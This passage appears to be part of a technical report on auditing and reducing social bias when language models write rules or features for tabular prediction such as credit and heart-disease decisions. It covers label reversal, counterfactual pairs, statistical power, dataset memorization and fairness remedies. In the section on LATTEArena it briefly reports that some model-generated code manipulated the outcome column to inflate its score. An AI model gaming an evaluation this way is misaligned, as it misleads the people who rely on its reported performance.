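The next test shows whether the model follows the labels when they contradict its prior knowledge. The auditor swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" in all eight records and asks the model for new rules. Savings are now associated with default, so a model that follows the labels would reverse its savings rule. If it doesn't, its prior knowledge has outweighed the labels, as happened in many of Han and colleagues' runs on census data.

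A complete reversal can look like a clerical error, so changing one association at a time is more revealing. The auditor can rearrange the housing column so that all four renters repaid and all four owners defaulted. If housing were unrelated to repayment, a perfect match in this direction would occur by chance once in 70 times. If the model still writes a rule against renters, that rule contradicts fairly strong evidence. The test can't show that the model's belief about renters is false, because the auditor invented the evidence.

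### Comparing counterfactual pairs

The auditor can also build counterfactual pairs from the lender's own applications, as the mortgage audit did with neighbourhoods. Comparing the decisions does not require labels, so the lender can use every application.

Suppose half of all applicants have the savings, whatever their sex, housing or marital status. Changing "married" to "divorced" then reverses the decision for half of the applicants, and so does changing "owns" to "rents". Changing the applicant's sex reverses no decisions, because no rule mentions sex.

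The marital-status result is direct evidence of different treatment. The housing result is not by itself evidence of unfairness, since a lender may use housing if it predicts repayment. The result for sex suggests only that the rules don't use sex directly, and they could still use a proxy for it. Some pairs also describe impossible people. If the auditor changes a man's sex but leaves "husband" in another column, the decision may depend on the contradiction.

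### Measuring group gaps

Detecting harm from a proxy requires data on outcomes. Suppose that renters and divorced people repay as reliably as anyone else. Among the women who would repay, 40% rent and 20% are divorced, compared with 20% and 10% of the men. Half of each group has the savings, and renting, divorce and savings are unrelated within each sex. The lender then approves 70% of the creditworthy women and 85% of the creditworthy men, an equal opportunity gap of −0.15. Without the marital-status rule, the gap would still be −0.10, entirely because of the rule about renters.

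An auditor sees only a sample. If the approval rates are p₁ and p₂ among n₁ women and n₂ men who repaid, the standard error of the gap is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

The table applies this to the lender. The last column gives the audit's chance of finding a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level.

| Repaid loans in each group | Standard error | 95% interval around a measured gap of −0.15 | Chance of detecting the gap |
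|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | −0.40 to +0.10 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.08 | −0.31 to +0.01 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.06 | −0.26 to −0.04 | 73% |
| 200 | 0.04 | −0.23 to −0.07 | 95% |

With 20 cases in each group, the audit will usually miss a gap in which 15 of every 100 creditworthy women are refused a loan they would have received as men. About one time in six, the measured gap will be zero or will favour women. False alarms are also common. If a predictor approves 70% of both groups, the approval rates in samples of 20 from each will differ by at least 0.10 about 60% of the time. With samples of 50, they will differ by that much about a third of the time. To detect a true gap of 0.05 reliably, the auditor would need roughly 1,250 cases per group.

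A model's rules are attractive when labels are scarce, but scarce labels also make it hard to measure how the rules affect different groups. The lender with eight labels has four repaid loans, perhaps two to women and two to men. With that split, the measured gap can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. These loans are also not held-out records, because the model was given them when it wrote the rules. If a third of borrowers are women and 80% of them repay, finding 50 women who repaid takes about 190 labelled loans. That is about six times the number of labels at which language models stopped outperforming a tabular foundation model in TabLens.

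The statistical parity gap is easier to estimate because it doesn't require repayment outcomes. With 5,000 unlabelled applications, half of them from women, the lender could estimate the gap to within about 0.03, but couldn't tell how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. If loan officers used to turn away most renters, the equal opportunity gap measured from past loans will understate the harm, because few renters will appear among the repaid loans.

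Lee and colleagues, who studied housing placements, warn that average fairness across groups can improve while the worst gap widens. They also found that giving the model up to ten more columns did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes increased them. A lender that adds a column should therefore measure the gap for each group again.

### Published diagnostic tools

Researchers have built tools for parts of this work, mostly to improve accuracy. Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, check whether a model knows which columns matter, in which direction and from what value. They tested GPT-3.5 and five small open models on eight datasets, with three scores:

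- for each key column, 1 − (rank the model gives it − 1) / (number of columns);
- the share of key columns for which the model states the right direction;
- for each numerical key column, 1 − |model's cut-off − best cut-off| / (range of the column).

The scores separate kinds of knowledge that a single accuracy figure would combine. GPT-3.5 was especially good at picking the key columns of German Credit but much worse at stating directions. Labelled examples didn't always help, and on German Credit they made its choice of key columns worse and less stable.

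The cut-off score can stay high despite a large relative error when a column has a few very large values. If savings range from 0 to $20,000 and the best cut-off is $500, a model's answer of $1,000 is twice the best value but still scores 0.975.

Lim and Yoon also used these checks to choose among ten FeatLLM rule sets. On German Credit with four labels, keeping the best three raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.58, the largest relative gain in the study at 10.5%. On Adult, there was essentially no gain. The results varied widely between the three random draws, and each reported gain comes from whichever of two selection methods did better on that task. With 16 labels on German Credit, the better method reached an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.64 for ordinary logistic regression.

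The main obstacle for a lender with eight labels is getting the answer key, because Lim and Yoon calculated the correct columns, directions and cut-offs from the labelled data. They suggest that experts could supply these instead, but that brings back the weaknesses of expert reading. If the labels are biased, the key is biased too, and a model that repeats the bias gets a perfect score. The direction and cut-off checks also cover only the key columns, two of the 20 in German Credit, so they would miss a false belief about any other column.

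Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, studied a technical bias, not a social one. They had four models build new columns using a fixed list of 21 operations, such as adding two columns or averaging one column within groups defined by another. They compared the models' choices with those of OpenFE, a program that searches for useful new columns by testing candidates. GPT-4o-mini chose multiplication 32% of the time, and five operations made up 94% of its choices, while ten operations made up 90% of OpenFE's.

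Over 27 datasets, features from GPT-4o-mini lowered the AUC by an average of 0.5% and those from Gemini 1.5 Flash by 1.2%, while OpenFE's raised it by 0.6%. When the researchers replaced the names of the operations with numbers, the preference for simple ones disappeared. Hiding names can therefore reveal a bias about methods as well as one about people. Correcting the bias against complex operations can also introduce social bias. For example, "average income in the applicant's postcode" uses one of the neglected complex operations, but it could easily be a proxy for race.

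*LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent benchmark of model-written features, doesn't measure fairness. It compares 24 configurations on 16 datasets, including German Credit, a second credit dataset and one on heart disease. It reports changes in accuracy or prediction error, the time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used, and the share of outputs that run without errors. It leaves out FeatLLM's rule format because yes-or-no rules can't express many numerical features. Neither Lim and Yoon nor Küken and colleagues measured gaps between groups.

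Hao and colleagues report that the configuration with the largest average gain in accuracy on validation data, 3.55 percentage points, gained only 0.73 points on test data. It lost 0.32 points when a system that combines several predictors used the same features. Some generated code manipulated the outcome column to inflate its score. A fairness score could mislead in the same way if a search selected features for a small gap between groups on validation data. The benchmark's logs of more than 4,000 runs are public, so researchers could probably measure gaps by age on German Credit without paying for new model output, but the estimates would be very uncertain because the test set would have only about 200 loans.

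### When the model already knows the dataset

Adult, German Credit and the common heart-disease data have been on the web for years, so a model may have been trained on them, which can distort the results of each of the six tests. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on tabular language models and found that all of them used public datasets and none checked whether the models had been trained on those datasets.

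| Test | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| Expert reading | Cut-offs from online tutorials look like knowledge of the subject |
| Neutral names | The values identify the dataset, so hiding the names changes little |
| Swapped descriptions | The model recognises the usual order of the columns and undoes the swap |
| Reversed labels | Memory of the true labels looks like a stubborn belief |
| Counterfactual pairs | In row-by-row prediction, the model recalls the answer for the real record and guesses for the altered one |
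| Group gaps | The held-out records are not new to the model, so the gap may differ for real applicants |

Han and colleagues reversed the labels on the Adult dataset, so part of the resistance they observed could come from the model's memory of that dataset rather than from a general belief about income.

Tests that ask a model to reproduce rows word for word detect only the most obvious cases of memorization. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions instead. Some questions hid values in a row and offered five possible completions, and others asked the model to pick the real row from a set that included four altered copies. All six open models in the main results showed familiarity with the Adult dataset, and five also showed familiarity with a dataset of credit-card defaults. But none of the models given the older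 word-for-word test on Adult reproduced any of 250 rows.

The questions may be a little too sensitive, because Silvestri and colleagues count any significant improvement over random guessing as a sign of familiarity with a dataset. A model that was never trained on the Adult data could still beat random guessing, because a husband is usually a man. The researchers found no familiarity with the Pima diabetes data, but they stress that their method cannot prove its absence. They also didn't measure how much familiarity raises a model's scores.

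Other evidence suggests that models recognise datasets more often than they recall whole rows. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart-disease dataset, including "ST_Slope" and "RestingECG" exactly as in the original, and produced realistic rows. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) found no sign that three models had memorised individual records, but all three could name a US census survey from its headings and first few rows.

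Memorization may have only a modest effect on scores. Grushina and colleagues compared 24 older datasets with eight published after October 2024. GPT-4o-mini's AUC without labels was 0.731 on the older datasets and 0.664 on the newer ones. But TabPFN-3 Plus, which learned from synthetic tables, also fell, from 0.736 to 0.693 with 16 labels. (The paper's text gives different averages but also shows both falling.) The newer datasets are therefore probably harder, and a memory probe flagged only two of the 24 older ones. This is evidence against a large average effect, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on Adult, the dataset on which many of the fairness results depend.

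A lender's private records largely avoid the problem, since the model is unlikely to have seen them. They also have the lender's real column names, coding errors and mix of applicants, but outsiders can't check the results. Recent public data can be shared, but they are useful only for a while. A dataset from late 2024 was new to GPT-4o-mini but may be familiar to a model released in 2026. A new edition of an annual survey may also reuse the old headings, so a model could recognise the survey without having seen the new rows.

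### Are written rules easier to audit?

Supporters of written rules argue that rules are easier to audit than a language model that judges each applicant separately, and for a short list they are right. The three rules above divide applicants into eight types, so an auditor can check the decision for each type. The rules also give the same record the same answer every time, so any difference within a counterfactual pair comes from the changed attribute, not from random variation.

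Rule sets are also faster to test. At the speeds Han and colleagues measured, a predictor with ready-made rules would take about two seconds to run as many evaluations as the mortgage audit needed, while a language model working row by row would take 25 to 37 hours.

Reading the rules is much less useful when a method averages 20 rule sets, as FeatLLM does, because the weight of each condition depends on the others in its set. Suppose three of the 20 sets count divorce against an applicant, and each of the three lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 0.20. The average falls by 0.03, which is enough to reject someone who would otherwise have scored 0.52 against a cut-off of 0.50 but makes no difference to most applicants. A reader who finds three such conditions among as many as 400 can't tell from the rules how many people they affect. Testing with counterfactual pairs can still show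 this with little computation.

The auditor has to test the program that makes the decisions as well as the printed list of rules, because FeatLLM's generated code can run without errors and still differ from the list. Rules also vary between runs, so the results of an audit apply only to the version tested.

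## Ways to reduce the harm, and what they cost

A lender or hospital can address a language model's biases and false beliefs before the model writes its rules, in the rules, or after the predictor produces a score. It can also choose not to use a language model. Most published remedies are for models that predict row by row, and most tests used hundreds or thousands of labelled records, so the results apply only partly to rules written from eight records.

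### Hiding columns and names

The simplest remedy is to leave sex, race and similar columns out of the prompt, so that the model can't write "Sex is in [F]". But the remaining columns often reveal which group a person belongs to. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) used TabPFN to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. The predictions were correct for 77% of people in a US income dataset, 91% in a dataset on public health insurance and 73% in German Credit. The German Credit result may be little better than always predicting the larger group.

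Hiding a column can also shift its effect to a proxy. Suppose group membership has a coefficient of −0.3 in the records, entirely because of past prejudice. The applicant's district has no effect of its own, but its correlation with membership is 0.6. With both columns standardised, a regression that omits membership gives the district a coefficient of −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18. A statistician can avoid this by keeping the membership column during fitting and then giving every applicant the same value for it, but eight records are too few to separate the two effects.

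More thorough cleaning can make predictions less fair. Correlation removal subtracts from each column the part that can be predicted linearly from the protected attribute. When Kenfack and colleagues applied it to both the labelled examples and the new records, the statistical parity gap on the income data nearly doubled. Because the subtraction differed by group, it left a trace in every column, from which TabPFN could recover the protected attribute with 100% accuracy. Cleaning only the labelled examples avoided this leak and reduced the gap.

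Hiding the column names as well blocks stereotypes that depend on words, but it blocks sound knowledge too. In the TabLLM tests, real names raised the AUC by an average of 0.088 when there were no labels, so hiding them would lower it by roughly that much.

### Four ways to ask for equal rates

Instructions against bias had mixed effects in the mortgage audit. A more systematic attempt comes from Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, who tried four methods on two income datasets, German Credit and a health-insurance dataset, with sex as the protected attribute:

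- **Optimised instruction.** A language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, sees the approval rates that result, and tries again, 100 times in all.
- **Soft prompt.** Training adjusts 50 numerical vectors that stand in for words, with a penalty for unequal approval probabilities. This requires access to the model's internals.
- **Chosen examples.** Each person's prompt contains similar people of the same sex, and the share of favourable labels among them differs for women and men.
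- **Self-refinement.** The model predicts 40 people at once, compares the groups' rates, and changes some answers if the rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

The table gives results for the Adult dataset. The parity ratio is the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The equalised-odds ratio similarly compares the groups' true-positive and false-positive rates.

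| Model and method | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalised-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary prompt | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 8B, optimised instruction | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Llama 8B, soft prompt | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B, chosen examples | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary prompt | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, optimised instruction | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
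| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Llama 70B, ordinary prompt | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B, self-refinement | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

All four methods brought approval rates closer together on the Adult dataset. But for Llama 8B, each of the three methods tested made the error rates less equal. Self-refinement lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by seven points, and on the insurance data it widened the difference in approval rates for both models tested. It also does not guarantee that two similar people receive the same answer.

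These results are probably better than the prompts would achieve on new records, because the researchers chose which prompts to report by their parity on the test records. Simple handwritten instructions such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions" helped some models and not others.

### Stating a definition of fairness

Instructions may have little effect because a model judging one applicant at a time has no information about its approval rates. In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) therefore show the model 12 people at once and state a definition of fairness, such as equal approval rates or equal opportunity. They repeat each batch in five orders and take a majority vote. The paper's current version tests GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model on income, reoffending and law-school admissions.

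Stating a group definition of fairness raised the fairness score and lowered accuracy in all 72 comparisons. Without examples, average accuracy fell from 0.678 to about 0.58. This is a large drop, because each batch contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing would score 0.50. Each batch also had the same mix of outcomes in both groups, so a perfect predictor would have satisfied every group definition with no loss of accuracy.

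The fairness score is weak evidence. Each group in a batch has six people, and the batch passes if the two groups' approval rates differ by no more than 0.2, which means a difference of at most one approval. Deciding each approval by coin toss would pass 61% of batches. With a stated fairness definition, the average scores on the three datasets ranged from 0.54 to 0.68, so some of the improvement could come from more random answers. The study also used this one score for every group-fairness definition, so it doesn't show whether a model told to equalise true-positive rates did so.

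Instructions to treat individuals alike did much better. When a batch contained two records that differed only in the protected attribute, telling the model to give them the same result raised the share of matching answers on the Adult dataset from 0.62 to 0.99. Accuracy rose as often as it fell. But the model saw both records together and could copy its first answer to the second, whereas real applications don't come in matched pairs.

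Equalizing approval rates is harder for a model that writes rules than for either kind of predictor, because it has no batch of applicants from which to calculate the rates its rules will produce. If the prompt requires equal rates anyway, an easy way to comply is to write a rule that counts being a woman as evidence of repayment, which a US lender can't lawfully use.

### Searching for better examples

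*SMITE* automates the choice of labelled examples. Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, take 20 new people at a time and find the 15 most similar labelled records of the same sex for each. The closest record becomes a stand-in for the new person, whose label nobody knows yet. The others are candidates for the prompt. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with one candidate for each person.
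2. Use each person's candidates alone as examples, predict all 20 stand-ins, and calculate the error.
3. Do the same with everyone's candidates together.
4. Add another candidate to the set that had the largest error in step 2.
5. After ten rounds, keep the combined set with the smallest error from step 3.

The error is

E = α · (share of wrong predictions) + (1 − α) · |statistical parity gap|,

with α set to 0.5. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results.

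| Examples | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.740 | 0.172 | 0.632 | 0.216 |
| Most similar | 0.735 | 0.162 | 0.644 | 0.196 |
| SMITE | 0.740 | 0.133 | 0.662 | 0.172 |

SMITE brings modest gains without reducing accuracy. The paper's most striking figure, a total error of 0.148 for Llama on Adult, is wrong, since its own formula gives 0.195. The method also needs a lot of data and computing. It drew on 43,869 labelled records for Adult, and as written it calls the model 210 times for every 20 people before it makes a prediction. Eight labelled records would be too few for it to search through.

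### Editing the rules

The main practical advantage of written rules is that an expert can delete a bad one in seconds. In the heart-disease example, the ill man had a predicted probability of 0.95 and a woman with identical measurements had 0.73. Deleting the two rules about sex would give both of them 0.88.

Deletion can also break the predictor. The lender in the audit example had one rule for repayment (savings) and two for default (renting and divorce), and it refused applicants with more points for default than for repayment. If an expert deletes both default rules, the predictor approves everyone, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. If the lender then requires savings, it approves 50% of creditworthy women and 50% of creditworthy men. The gap is still zero, but both groups are worse off than under the original rules, which approved 70% of these women and 85% of these men. After any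 deletion, the lender has to set the weights and cut-off again and measure the result.

Limiting the permitted columns is more systematic. A short program can discard any rule that uses a column outside an approved list, whatever the model was told. The list can also specify the direction of a column's effect, so that higher savings, for example, never count against an applicant. This protects against backwards rules if the expert who sets the directions gets them right. A sensible expert could still get one wrong in the German Credit dataset, where the housing codes appear to be mislabelled.

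The labels can do some of this correction if the weights are free to change sign, which FeatLLM doesn't allow. Consider a backwards rule that holds for 40% of its own class and 60% of the other, and a correct rule with those shares exchanged. With four labelled records of each class, the backwards rule looks backwards 59% of the time, and so does the correct rule 17% of the time. If all rules were of these two kinds, reversing those that look backwards would do more good than harm only if at least 23% of them were truly backwards:

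0.174 / (0.174 + 0.594) ≈ 0.23.

Han and colleagues report that 36% of the unweighted German Credit rules were no better than chance, compared with 3% for diabetes. Letting the rules' weights take either sign might therefore help with the credit rules, but it would probably damage the diabetes rules. A user with eight labeled examples doesn't know which case applies.

### Adjusting the cut-offs afterwards

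A lender can leave a predictor's scores unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the scores are accurate for both sexes.

| Score | Share who repay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 50 | 30 |
| Middle | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| Low | 20% | 20 | 40 |

With the same cut-off for men and women, the lender approves everyone with a high or middle score. To approve 70% of each group, it refuses ten men with middle scores and approves ten women with low scores.

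| | One cut-off | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 80 | 70 |
| Women approved | 60 | 70 |
| Creditworthy men approved | 63 of 67 | 57 of 67 |
| Creditworthy women approved | 45 of 53 | 47 of 53 |
| Loans that default | 32 | 36 |

The statistical parity gap disappears, and the equal opportunity gap moves from −0.09 to +0.04. Six men who would have repaid lose their loans, and two women who will repay get one. Eight more women get loans they will default on, which may leave them worse off than if they had been refused.

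If the women's low scores result from a false rule and the ten added women actually repay 60% of the time, six creditworthy women replace six creditworthy men, and defaults don't rise. Removing the false rule would still be better, because that would help all the women the rule misjudges.

The same conflict between measures occurs in real data. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains a second model to predict a person's sex from the predictor's output, and trains the predictor to prevent this. On the Adult dataset, the method cut the statistical parity gap from 0.181 to 0.048 but raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.096 to 0.218. Adjustments that target error rates do better on equal opportunity. One of them cut the equal opportunity gap by race on COMPAS from 0.236 to 0.022, although accuracy fell from 0.646 to 0.605.

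### Post-processing a closed model

Separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's group. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, avoid this by having the language model estimate the group. Their method needs only the model's answer probabilities, so it works with commercial models whose internals are secret:

1. Ask the model how likely each outcome is for a record that omits the protected attribute.
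2. Ask how likely each group is, given each outcome ("Given the income is >$50k, what is the race?").
3. Multiply the answers to get a probability for every combination of group and outcome.
4. Correct these probabilities with a logistic regression fitted to labelled records whose groups are known.
5. Fit a standard fairness algorithm to the corrected probabilities.

For two groups and statistical parity, the theory behind the method leads to a simple rule. Approve the applicant with record x if

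P(repay | x) + t · [P(woman | x) / P(woman) − P(man | x) / P(man)] > ½,

where t is just large enough to close the gap. Suppose half of all applicants are women and t is 0.05. An applicant with a 46% chance of repaying, whose record looks 80% likely to be a woman's, gets 0.46 + 0.05 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.52 and is approved. One with a 53% chance of repaying and a record only 30% likely to be a woman's gets 0.49 and is refused. A man whose record resembles a typical woman's benefits as well.

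Xian and colleagues tested three tabular and two text datasets with GPT-4o and three open models. On the Adult dataset, with fewer than 1,000 labelled records, the method achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the same algorithms fitted to the original table. The method learns from only four numbers per person, compared with 97 columns in the original table. With more records, the small number of inputs limits the method, and the algorithms fitted to the original table overtake it.

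The method depends on how well the model guesses the group. On COMPAS, the model's answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 0.66, where 0.50 is chance, and leaving out the questions about race did no harm. The method also again requires several calls to the language model for every applicant. If a lender estimates each applicant's probable race to adjust the decision, a court may still find that it is treating people differently by race.

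### Language-model remedies against conventional ones

Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight conventional methods with eight language-model methods on Adult, COMPAS and the credit-customer data, using two protected attributes in each dataset. The conventional methods clean the training data, add a fairness goal to the training, adjust the predictions or combine several predictors. Li and colleagues applied each one to four standard types of predictor. The language-model methods were all run on GPT-4o-mini and differ in the 16 labelled examples they put in the prompt. One uses random examples, one flips some labels, three specify the mix of groups and outcomes, and three search for a good set of examples.

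The conventional methods had statistical parity gaps that were 48% smaller on average, equal opportunity gaps that were 60% smaller, and accuracy that was 11% higher. The differences were statistically significant in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with four stronger models, including GPT-5, didn't change the overall result on the Adult dataset.

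The average hides large differences between tasks. The table shows equal opportunity gaps averaged over each family's eight methods.

| Task | Conventional | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Adult, race | 0.063 | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.095 | 0.491 |
| Credit, sex | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| Credit, age | 0.020 | 0.073 |

More than half of the language model's total comes from the COMPAS race task. Without that task, the conventional methods' advantage on this measure falls from 60% to about 35%. On Adult, the best language-model method, which searched for a balanced set of examples, had a gap by sex of 0.028 and an accuracy of 0.817. The best conventional method had the same gap but was more accurate, at 0.845.

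The comparison is also unequal because the conventional predictors learned from 80% of each dataset, while the language model was given 16 records. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on all the training records, the gaps shrank to about those of the conventional predictors, but the fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer in any comparison. Each fine-tuning run cost about $8 and took about an hour. Cleaning the data first reduced the fine-tuned models' gaps by roughly 40%.

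The result may be different when there are few labels. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a conventional predictor with a fairness constraint on 50 records from Adult, and it had an accuracy of 0.76 and a parity ratio of only 0.57, compared with 0.77 and 0.94 for Llama 8B with the optimised instruction. With only a few dozen records per group, there is little data for enforcing a fairness constraint. The way the researchers selected prompts favours the language model, but the comparison is closer to the conditions in which people use these methods. Conventional methods are the better choice for an organisation with thousands of labels.

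### Doing without the language model

The simplest replacement is conventional shrinkage, which starts every coefficient at zero and lets the data move it. In the orthogonal design used earlier, the expected estimate is

β · n·t² / (s² + n·t²),

so it is too small but always has the right sign. Individual estimates have the wrong sign exactly as often as those of least squares, which in the earlier example was far less often than with the language model's false guess. The cost appears when the guess is right. If the true coefficient is +0.4 and there are eight records, shrinkage gets the sign wrong about 13% of the time, and a prior centred on the correct value almost never does.

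These options can be combined. For example, a lender could use the language model's guesses for debt and income but start the coefficients of suspected proxies at zero, so that any weight they gained would come from the data.

Tabular foundation models have more predictive power. TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables, so it has no stereotypes about women or renters, but it still learns whatever patterns the labelled records contain. On the Adult dataset, Kenfack and colleagues measured a statistical parity gap of 0.170 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.088 for TabPFN, compared with 0.140 and 0.110 for an older Llama model. TabPFN was more accurate, at 86% compared with 76%. A similar model trained on real tables was not consistently less fair than those trained on synthetic ones.

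Balancing the groups among the labelled examples made little difference. Keeping only examples whose protected attribute is hard to guess worked better. This method uses a separate classifier to predict the attribute and discards every example for which the classifier can rule out one of the groups with 95% confidence. On Adult, it reduced TabPFN's statistical parity gap to 0.055 and its equal opportunity gap to 0.039, but accuracy fell to 82%, partly because fewer examples remained. A user with only eight labelled examples could hardly discard any.

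FairTFM, described in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026), builds fairness into the training instead. In each synthetic training table, a randomly chosen column serves as the protected attribute. One part of the network learns to predict that column for new rows, while the shared part learns to make those predictions fail. Across 120 tasks from US census surveys, FairTFM's fairness gaps were 32–75% smaller than those of TabPFN-2.5, and its accuracy was 2–11% lower. The two most accurate models in the comparison were also the least fair. FairTFM did less well when age was the protected attribute, where conventional methods with a fairness constraint did better on error rates.

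### What remains when the records are biased

None of these replacements removes a bias in the records themselves. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested one form of it by removing 70% of the women with long working hours from Adult and training on 500 of the remaining records. TabPFN's statistical parity gap, averaged over race and sex, rose from 0.16 to 0.23. A random forest's rose from 0.12 to 0.16. TabPFN's knowledge of how tables usually behave couldn't replace the missing women. (The study's results on heart disease need caution, because it lists 303 patients but describes training sets of 500.)

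Wrong labels are harder to handle than missing records, because they also distort the equal opportunity gaps researchers use to judge models such as FairTFM. Statistical parity doesn't depend on the labels, but enforcing it would equalise prediction rates even between groups that really differ in how often they are ill.

Outside evidence can correct the predictions if someone knows how often the records are wrong. Suppose a clinic records 90% of men's heart disease and 60% of women's. If the predictor gives a patient a 10% chance of a recorded diagnosis, the chance of disease is 0.10/0.9, or 11%, for a man and 0.10/0.6, or 17%, for a woman. With a 15% threshold for further tests, only the woman needs them. This assumes that doctors miss the same share of women's cases at every level of risk. If they actually record 80% of women's cases, her risk is 12.5% and she gets tests she doesn't need.

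### Which remedies need to know the group

Many remedies require data on a protected attribute, such as race, for past borrowers or patients, and some also require it for each new person. This is a serious obstacle in US lending, because lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, and using the answer in a decision is disparate treatment.

| Remedy | Group needed to build it | Group needed for each decision |
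|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the protected column | No | No |
| Deleting a rule | No, except to measure the effect | No |
| Stating a group definition for a batch | No | Yes |
| Self-refinement | No | Yes |
| Examples matched to the person's group, including SMITE | Yes | Yes |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting for missed diagnoses | Yes | Yes |
| Xian and colleagues' post-processing | Yes | No, the model estimates it |
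| Examples whose group is hard to guess | Yes | No |
| FairTFM | Yes | No |

Hospitals usually record patients' sex and age and can lawfully use them for care, so remedies that need this information for each decision are more practical there.

### Closing a gap without correcting the belief

A fairness adjustment can meet its target metric and still leave a false belief in place. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans and all would repay, but the lender follows a false rule and refuses every renter. If 40 of the women and 20 of the men rent, the lender approves 60 women and 80 men. To close the gap, it then approves 20 of the refused women. Both groups now have an approval rate of 80%, and the equal opportunity gap is zero, but the lender still refuses 20 women and 20 men because they rent. Deleting the rule would also have closed the gap, and the lender would have approved all 200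 applicants.

Some false beliefs produce no gap between groups. If a rule diagnoses diabetes from a fasting glucose of 140 mg/dL instead of 126, and equal shares of men and women with diabetes fall between the two values, the rule misses the same share of each. No method that compares groups will correct this error. The remedy is to check the cut-off against a current guideline and change it.

Correcting a false belief can also leave a social bias untouched. For example, correcting the glucose cut-off doesn't change a rule in the same list that counts being a woman as evidence of health. The calibrated prior width and the robust mixture don't compare groups, so they can weaken a false belief about cholesterol but leave a prejudice in place if the records contain it too.
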